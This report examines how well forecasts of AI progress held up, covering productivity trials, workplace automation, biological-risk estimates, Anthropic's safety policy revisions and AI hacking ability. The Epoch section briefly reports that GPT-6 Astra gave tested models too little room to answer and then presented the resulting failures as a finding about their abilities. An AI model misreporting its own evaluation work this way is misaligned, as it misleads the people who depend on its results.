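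Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

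METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". That is a reasonable reading of the results and interviews together, but the measurements alone do not establish it. METR called the data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but respondents can misjudge its effect. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value because measuring speed can overstate AI's benefit. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

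METR doubted that the gains were as large as survey respondents reported. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast but actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents were wrong by the same factor, a reported gain of 1.4 to 2 would really be 0.9 to 1.3, a range that includes no gain. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different workers, newer models and a question about value.

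METR's newest experiment avoids both problems because all participants use AI and do the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

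This figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can measure exactly how fast the script runs. But a gain this large between two models makes it risky to plan around a measurement of last year's tools, whatever the result.

### Why high scores can coexist with failed tasks

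Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work to the standard it expects of employees. The October test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

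The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement, as METR also found in its tests of research ability. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

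A simple calculation shows how a model can score well on a list of requirements and still be unable to do the job. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements, all of them essential, and a model meets each with independent probability q. It completes the whole assignment with probability q¹⁰:

| Share of requirements met | Assignments fully acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
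| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the pattern could mislead forecasters in both directions. Those who see scores rise from 40% to 65% may expect automation too soon, while those who see that almost no assignments are acceptable may conclude that automation is far away, just before the share of acceptable ones begins to climb steeply.

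AI-written code can also pass a test without being usable. In one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, software maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected about half of them. A forecaster who had predicted the benchmark score exactly could still have overestimated the amount of usable code by a factor of two.

AI may be at an early stage of improvement in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The newer agents also had better supporting software, which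 may account for some of the increase. Even so, a forecaster who concluded from the original 2.5% that AI would stay useless for freelance work would have been wrong, as would one who expected it to replace most freelancers by now.

### Four public predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger recorded four misses, three by company leaders and one by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It did not grade forecasts about driverless cars, but Elon Musk's forecast for Tesla also belongs among the misses.

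| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 |

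Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, which would have been bad advice. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has a shortage. But these figures concern the demand for radiologists, while the sentence in the table is about whether AI would read scans better. Hospitals may need as many radiologists as before even if software reads scans better than they do, because radiologists have other duties and doctors may order more scans if scans become cheaper. Hinton added at the time that it might take ten years, which would have moved the deadline to 2026.

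Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, five years later than Musk had forecast, with a small number of cars and an employee in each to monitor safety. Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had only about 2,500 by the end of that year. Driverless cars work, and in several cities anyone can order one, but the fleets grew far more slowly than they could have if a software update had made cars already on the road driverless.

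Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and the accuracy of his forecast depends heavily on this. In February 2026, five months after his deadline, METR cited an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes programmers save to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The estimate leaves out other AI tools and AI-written code that people submitted themselves, so AI's true share was higher, but probably far below 90%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast was much closer for companies like his own than for the software industry.

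Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would not have predicted how much productivity would rise. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher is only somewhat more than twice as productive.

Altman's forecast is the hardest to score because he wrote only that people "may" see these agents. AI Forecast Ledger rated it a miss. Models struggled with Epoch AI's office work, which supports that rating for most occupations, but the rating looks too harsh for programmers. By the end of 2025, enough programmers relied on AI agents that METR could no longer recruit a representative group willing to work without them for its trial.

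People remember these four predictions partly because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. All four were about what would happen outside a laboratory. In Hinton's and Amodei's cases, progress in AI itself came much closer to the forecast than the change in ordinary work did.

### The case for slow diffusion

Kapoor and fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained such misses in general terms in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate advances in AI from its use and its economic effects, which they argue come slowly. A hospital or an airline can't let software make decisions that could endanger people until it knows how the software fails, and it can learn much of that only through use. Companies must also rearrange jobs, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Better models do little to speed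 up some of this work, so doubling the pace of AI research would not necessarily double the pace of economic change.

Their argument does not depend on AI being weak. They also warn that the number of users overstates how much AI is used. Surveys in 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but after accounting for how often people used it, researchers estimated that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

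The best evidence against slow adoption is that businesses have paid for AI much faster than forecasters expected, with revenue exceeding forecasts two years running. In software at least, organisations did not need decades to reorganise. Claude Code reached a 4% share of GitHub changes only about a year after Anthropic released it, and programmers chose to rely on agents before any trial had clearly shown that agents saved them time.

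Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that software is the easiest case. Programmers like trying new tools, a computer can check much of their work, and they can undo a mistake before it reaches a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion in annualised revenue is also well under 1% of US GDP, so it could keep growing very fast for several years and still be small relative to the whole economy.

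The national figures so far fit the slow-diffusion view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which limits the effect. He put the gain at about 0.6% when including the stock market boom that came with the construction. These gains would exist even if nobody had yet become more productive by using AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

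However, a large gain confined to a small group would not show up clearly in national statistics. If AI made the workers who produce 2% of GDP 1.5 times as productive, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by 1%. Spread over two or three years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Furman's estimate is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but weak evidence about AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

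### Companies that expected too much or too little

Another weakness of revenue as a measure of usefulness is that it includes purchases by companies that expected more than they got. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats after one month and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna had already stopped most hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

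It is only an inference that Klarna had overestimated AI, since Siemiatkowski blamed the company's focus on cost. Klarna kept using AI, and by November 2025 it said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The company seems to have been roughly right about how many conversations AI could handle, but wrong about how well customers would be served without enough human agents.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, offered the workers their jobs back and admitted that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank had based the cuts on a forecast that it would need fewer people,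 but it misjudged its workload, which depends on how many customers call as well as on what the bot can do.

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, seems to have made the opposite mistake. It did not announce its own assistant, based on GPT-4, until April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch. In May it told investors that it had seen "no noticeable impact" from ChatGPT early in the year, but since March the chatbot had been slowing its growth in new customers. Its shares lost almost half their value in a day. In October 2025 Chegg cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

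Chegg published no forecast of how quickly students would switch, so the claim that it acted late because it underestimated their speed is again an inference. Acting earlier might not have saved it either, since students could get similar help from ChatGPT for free. But the case is a counterexample to the view that AI spreads slowly, because Chegg's customers could switch without retraining or a committee's approval. A company that is slow to adopt AI can still lose its business quickly if its customers adopt it sooner.

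Epoch AI made one such decision without relying on a forecast. Its October test included a basic chart-making task, but Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. It could do this safely because a bad chart is easy to spot and redo, whereas a bank that mistakenly dismisses its call-centre staff learns of the mistake from its customers.

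## Biological risk forecasts and company safety thresholds

An AI company cannot undo an epidemic that its model helped someone cause, so leading developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards before their models become dangerous. To keep that promise, a company has to judge how close its models are to becoming dangerous and how fast they are getting there.

### How a safety framework works

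The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, needed only ASL-2. A later model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

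The ASL-3 safeguards covered theft and misuse. Anthropic had to protect a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

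Anthropic planned to test its models for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A method that helps as much as doubling the computing power counts as a doubling. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

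The fourfold rule works at any pace of progress because faster progress brings the next test forward. The three-month rule, however, depends on the pace. It covers improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which Anthropic could not measure in effective compute.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, but chose different testing intervals. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

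### How faster progress uses up a buffer

If a measure of ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table applies this formula to METR's earlier and more recent doubling times for time horizons.

| Time elapsed | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
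| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

Suppose a developer tests every six months and sets its warning at half the dangerous level. At the slower rate, a model just below the warning reaches about 90% of the dangerous level by the next test. At the faster rate, it passes the dangerous level after 3.6 months, and the developer doesn't find out until the next test, 2.4 months later.

The buffer must also cover lead time, the time between deciding to prepare and being ready. If the developer starts building safeguards only after a warning and they take six months, the buffer has to cover a year of growth in total. That requires a 3.3-fold buffer at the slower growth rate and a tenfold buffer at the faster one. These rates come from software tasks, and dangerous biological abilities may grow at a different pace.

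In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six, because its teams had found that three months left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that the tests in one area had never been designed to establish that buffer. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Underestimating a model's current capability in this way reduces the actual buffer even if the model doesn't improve.

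Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk. In the meantime, it had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This rule depends less on forecasting than a fixed buffer does, but it only works if the stronger safeguards are ready when the doubt arises.

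### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Outside experts expected some of the relevant AI abilities to arrive much later than they did. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain abilities.

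One of these was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The test has 322 questions, developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on questions in their specialities.

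A forecaster with a late median can still give an early date some probability, but most of the group's medians were at least five years too late for something that was only months away. The test was also new, so forecasters had no published series of scores to extrapolate. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained a second ability on its list, giving strong answers to long questions about making biological threats, though that result is closely related to the first.

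Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates of the risk:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

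The last row combines two safeguards. AI companies can supply only the first, which is keeping their models' weights private and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The second is a government requirement that companies making synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

When the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts after o3's result, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The first group had forecast 1.5% if AI reached the ability in the second row, which it now has. Perhaps the second group was less worried to begin with, or perhaps people overestimate how much a test result will change their minds. Either way, a company should not treat the fivefold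 increase as a measurement of how much risk the test score implies.

We will learn little from the outcome about which estimate was better. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so such a year would favour the lower estimate by only 1.01 to 1.

### The AI Digest forecast for OpenAI

The AI Digest respondents, who forecast most 2025 benchmarks well, also forecast changes to OpenAI's risk ratings. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, which it did. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category.

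If the three ratings were independent, a forecaster with the right probabilities would see all three rise about 12% of the time. So the survey is only weak evidence of a bias towards predicting slow progress.

A model could qualify for OpenAI's high rating either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted that models could produce truly novel threats, and they seem to have been right. They also doubted that models would give novices meaningful help. Epoch AI considers this a mistake, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard by the end of the year.

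The question, however, was about OpenAI's rating, and a company can raise a rating without proof that its model is dangerous. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, became the first model that OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Some forecasters may therefore have judged the models of mid-2025 correctly but underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be.

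### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had taken the same precaution two months earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Its tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, questions about virology, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after these tests, the company could not rule out that the model provided the level of help that required ASL-3. According to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

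In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 requirements "may become relevant in the next year or two", and they did 20 months later. Nobody can score this forecast properly because "may" isn't a probability, but it was far closer than the experts' dates for the virology test. However, Anthropic had better information about its next models than the experts did, and it decided for itself when the requirements applied.

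The company was already preparing the ASL-3 safeguards when it made that forecast. In October 2024 it published a plan with several layers of protection, including filters that check users' questions and the model's answers in real time. If it had waited for a warning before starting, it might well have had to delay Opus 4. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the final requirements slightly, so that it no longer had to guard against theft of model weights by employees with access to the systems that handle them. It argued that such theft added little to the biological risk, because large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak.

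### Safeguards and thresholds in 2026

Anthropic still applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It treated the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to judge whether its models can help with novel weapons. Its system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

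The threshold for novel weapons has also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at AI that could significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert support make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Since May, to cross the threshold, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose skills such a weapon would otherwise require. This requires a more capable model, but the weapon's consequences now only need to be comparable to those of COVID-19. A February forecast of when a model would cross the threshold therefore referred to a different threshold from the one in force in June.

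Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate users. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests because its filters were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 still blocked work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology.

A company can have a safeguard ready and still fail to switch it on. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Even a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would not have prevented this failure.

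In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The case shows that people with relevant skills used Claude for worrying work, but not how much it helped them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

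The best evidence suggests that AI's effect on novices' laboratory work in 2025 was smaller than the companies feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

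All participants could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three-quarters. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI finished that task about six days earlier. Across the tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

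After the planned analysis found no clear effect, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is consistent with a modest benefit, but the estimate deserves less weight because they chose this analysis after seeing the results.

Models were weakest on exact details, often giving participants wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a novice learns more about handling cells from watching someone do it. A high score on written questions about fixing experiments evidently doesn't mean that a model can guide a beginner through an experiment.

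The trial weakens the case that the models of mid-2025 had already made novices dangerous, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3. The company's policy required stronger safeguards when it couldn't rule out significant help, and the trial's result is still compatible with a 2.6-fold benefit. Real attackers might also have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

### Experts who expected too much

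The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. They were the second group to estimate the epidemic risk at 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
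| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast error for the group using AI was far too large to be due to chance. If the true success rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. Forecasters had overestimated both how well novices could do unaided and how much AI would help.

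Experts in the earlier study underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, while this group overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. The two groups were different, so this doesn't show that the same people made both mistakes. But moving every forecast towards faster progress after o3's result would have made the forecasts for the trial even less accurate.

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the results and the virologists' were furthest, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Virologists may underestimate how difficult their routine work is for a beginner.

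Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them didn't change their estimates. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts imply slow improvement, and results from newer models could soon prove them wrong. If a new trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

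Active Site's results also show how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication. A measure of ability that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 4.5-fold in that time.

### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) complained of this delay when it rewrote its policy on 24 February, six days after the trial was published. It called the situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that they were low-risk. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

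Anthropic's original policy assumed that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold. The company would then strengthen its own safeguards and use the evidence to convince governments and rival companies to do the same. In practice, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time AI reached the higher thresholds, where one company could not provide adequate safeguards alone. But governments moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

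Other assumptions had proved correct. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost and had developed better filters because of the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic mistakenly expected clearer tests and governments to act sooner. It did not blame the failures on AI advancing faster than it had expected. This supports Grey and Segerie's claim that safeguards can fall behind capabilities, but not their explanation that developers underestimate the pace of progress. Faster progress still made the problem worse by leaving less time for studies and for governments to respond.

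The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops Anthropic's commitment to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic instead promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic's main argument for giving up the commitment is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose influence. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The revision therefore rests on a forecast about competitors rather than about AI, and Anthropic gave no probability for it.

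Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a broken promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic may now release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Two weeks earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but warned that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

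*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and the 2023 text helped create that impression. That text allowed ordinary amendments, but the only case it gave for substantially loosening the restrictions was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, which is far more extreme than competition between American companies.

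Anthropic can still choose to pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December, retains some commitments to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers or whose help has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has revised this definition twice and admits that it has been hard to make precise. For such a model, the company would delay development if it had a clear lead and could not yet show that the risk was contained, or if every serious competitor had stronger protections. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition is met.

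## Hacking ability and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six weeks after giving up its general commitment to pause, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic could identify the danger by testing the finished model, but defenders needed a forecast because making computer networks harder to attack can take months or years.

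### Expectations in 2025 and early 2026

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast for defenders, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely, and judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that did not.

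The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimates models' 80% time horizons as METR does, but only on tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AI Digest's respondents had also underestimated hacking ability in their forecast for Cybench.

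### What Anthropic found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

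The improvement looked much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the CyberGym score still gave little idea of how many flaws the model would find.

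Anthropic's staff worried most about the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from start to finish, and that this was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests. It planned to develop them on a less capable model before offering a model like Mythos Preview to the public.

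Eleven partners got access first, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. In October the company opened its most capable models to security professionals who passed its checks, with three levels of access.

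### Whether Anthropic expected the jump

Anthropic called Mythos Preview's improvement in benchmark scores a "striking leap", and Cheng and colleagues called the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". Both comparisons are with earlier models rather than with a forecast, so they don't show whether Anthropic was surprised.

The state of Anthropic's safeguards is indirect evidence that Mythos Preview's hacking ability arrived sooner than the company had planned. Anthropic had started work on its stronger biological safeguards well before it needed them, but in late May 2026 it still said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic could also have seen the problem coming and found it hard to solve.

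The partners' expectations are also unclear. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before they had the model, but that doesn't show what they had predicted.

AISI's surprise is much better documented, because it had recorded its two estimates before testing the model. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Its tasks had become too easy to show which, as Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

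### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

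| Network | Model | Successful runs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | December 2026 |
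| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the first version had failed to finish, and this is better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved since its announcement.

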